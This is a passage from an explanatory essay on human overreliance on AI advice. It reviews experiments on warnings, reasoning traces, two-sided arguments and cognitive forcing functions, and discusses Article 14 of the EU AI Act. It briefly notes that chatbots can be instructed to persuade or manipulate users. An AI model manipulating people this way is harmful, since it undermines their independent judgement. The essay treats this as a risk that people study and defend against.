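*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better result. People given the general warning read that language models can sound confident while being wrong and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate. A more specific version added that this AI had been instructed to make them agree, or disagree, with the position under discussion.

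Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt the machine's intentions as well as its ability. With the specific version, they also know which way to correct. But a chatbot instructed to persuade may still have good evidence, like the one that argued people out of conspiracy theories. A warning about its motives could therefore make people resist true claims too, and we can't tell from a smaller change of opinion whether that has happened.

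Bo and colleagues compared several remedies, including a disclaimer and highlighting parts of the answer, using wrong advice from a language model on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that the remedies reduced overreliance but failed to improve appropriate reliance. People mostly became more sceptical of the advice but no better at judging it.

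### Does it help to show the machine's reasoning?

Many language models now generate a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. A reader could follow the steps and find a mistake, but the trace does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, and pages of plausible reasoning may just make the model look competent.

Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. Each person judged whether each of eight AI answers was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were correct.

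| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgements were as accurate as those of people who saw two-sided arguments (60.4% in each group). Only the one-sided argument increased overreliance. These results are more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right and that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong.

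The two-sided arguments look better as a remedy for overtrust in particular, because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference that size could easily be chance.

The traces may have helped by confusing participants. When participants called a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, since most of those answers were wrong. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often, 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the traces. A company that chose explanations by how much users liked them would therefore pick the one-sided arguments, which increased overreliance.

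*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people on general-knowledge questions, supports the worry about one-sided explanations. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers.

People notice some flaws in displayed reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation and an AI's step-by-step judgement of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of people spotted a contradiction and 66% an invented detail, but only 39% noticed a missing crucial step. When the reasoning was flawless, 16% still reported an error.

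Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that AI models produced without tampering. Everyone in the experiment had to answer a question about errors, so these detection rates may well be too high for ordinary use, where nobody asks that question.

Confident wording such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39%, without changing how much they trusted the AI or agreed with it. The confident tone seems to have made them less careful, an effect that a trust questionnaire would not have detected.

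### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

A two-sided explanation includes an argument that the user may not want to hear. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offer some evidence on whether people would tolerate such explanations. They asked 121 people about their values, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare a presentation for work.

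For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because it would show care for the friend. The second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose the third adviser, which matched their values but not the decision those values seemed to favour, 40% of the time. They chose the first, which matched both, 31% of the time, and the second, which matched only the decision, 29% of the time.

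Park and colleagues suggest that people may like an alternative view if it starts from their own values, but the design also allows the simpler explanation that people just picked the decision they preferred. Two advisers recommended the party and only one recommended staying at home, so people who wanted to go were split between two advisers, while everyone who wanted to stay could choose the same one. If the simpler explanation is right, these results would mean that the questionnaire predicted people's preferred decision 60% of the time. Matching reasons made no detectable difference to which of the two party advisers people chose.

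When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, the preference for the third one disappeared. They also grew more cautious as the adviser's role expanded, refusing all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. But the dilemmas had no right answers, and nobody had to follow any advice, so the experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether its reasons would have misled them.

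### Making people think before they accept

Forced-decision designs interrupt the user instead of changing how the machine communicates. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots already use some, such as checklists. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses a 2021 Harvard experiment on them. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient three times out of four.

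Some people saw an AI's suggested ingredient and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked its ingredient was 64% with immediate advice and 48% with the other three designs, which worked about equally well. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

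Even so, overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 56% with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that forcing gained 19 points on wrong advice and lost about 5 on right advice:

$$0.25\times 19 - 0.75\times 5 = 1$$

So this design only narrowly passes the test. It would be much more useful where copying an AI's mistake does more harm than missing a good suggestion, as it can in medicine.

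Participants found the forcing designs more complicated. Those who enjoy hard thinking gained the most from them, but they also trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it again. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM thinks that doctors and lawyers may tolerate the extra effort, but that consumers usually abandon products that require it.

Newer AI tools do longer jobs, so people have more to check than a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to check an AI's plan for a writing task, such as an analysis of product reviews, and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about what the plan took for granted, others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both.

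The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental load. Doing both exercises seemed no better, and possibly worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. A designer who relied on users' opinions of which remedy helped would have chosen the wrong one, as with the explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

Making people try harder isn't enough. Marcoccia and colleagues found that small payments for accuracy left most of the chatbot's effect in place in the film trivia experiments, and a person can think carefully about a question and still have no way to check the answer.

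Telling people afterwards who was right taught them to discount a bad assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This feedback also worked when the AI gave a fixed written hint without any conversation, but it didn't work in the same way when the advice came from other people.

Feedback changes perceived competence by giving people real evidence of how competent the machine is, which a disclaimer can't do. It is therefore the most promising of these remedies by the section's test, since it should lower trust only in machines that deserve less of it. But feedback is sometimes missing or late. A driver gets no feedback on how the car handles parked vehicles until it encounters one, and a patient may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. People also can't tell from a machine's good overall record which of its next answers will be wrong.

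### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

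The article mainly binds the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, and many medical devices that contain AI. A general chatbot that answers questions about films is not high-risk. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a machine that recommended drone strikes.

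Under the 2024 text, the duties start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duties may start later than the original text states.

Kim and colleagues described the draft of Article 14 as requiring approaches that prevent overreliance. The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the tendency, and a person can be aware of it and still have it. There is poor evidence that awareness is enough to prevent overreliance. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had been trained to judge a chatbot's output, but they still did much worse with flawed advice. The training may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it didn't solve the problem. Familiarity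 with AI terms didn't protect people in the flood experiment either.

A supplier could still do more than put a notice in the manual. The duty to let people interpret and override the output allows calibrated expressions of doubt, or a screen that hides the recommendation until the user has entered a judgement. Kim and colleagues argue against requiring any one wording by law because small changes in phrasing alter the effect. They recommend testing each remedy on users before release.

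Article 14 does prescribe behaviour in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This gives less protection if both people know which face the machine has chosen before they compare the pictures, because they could easily make the same mistake.
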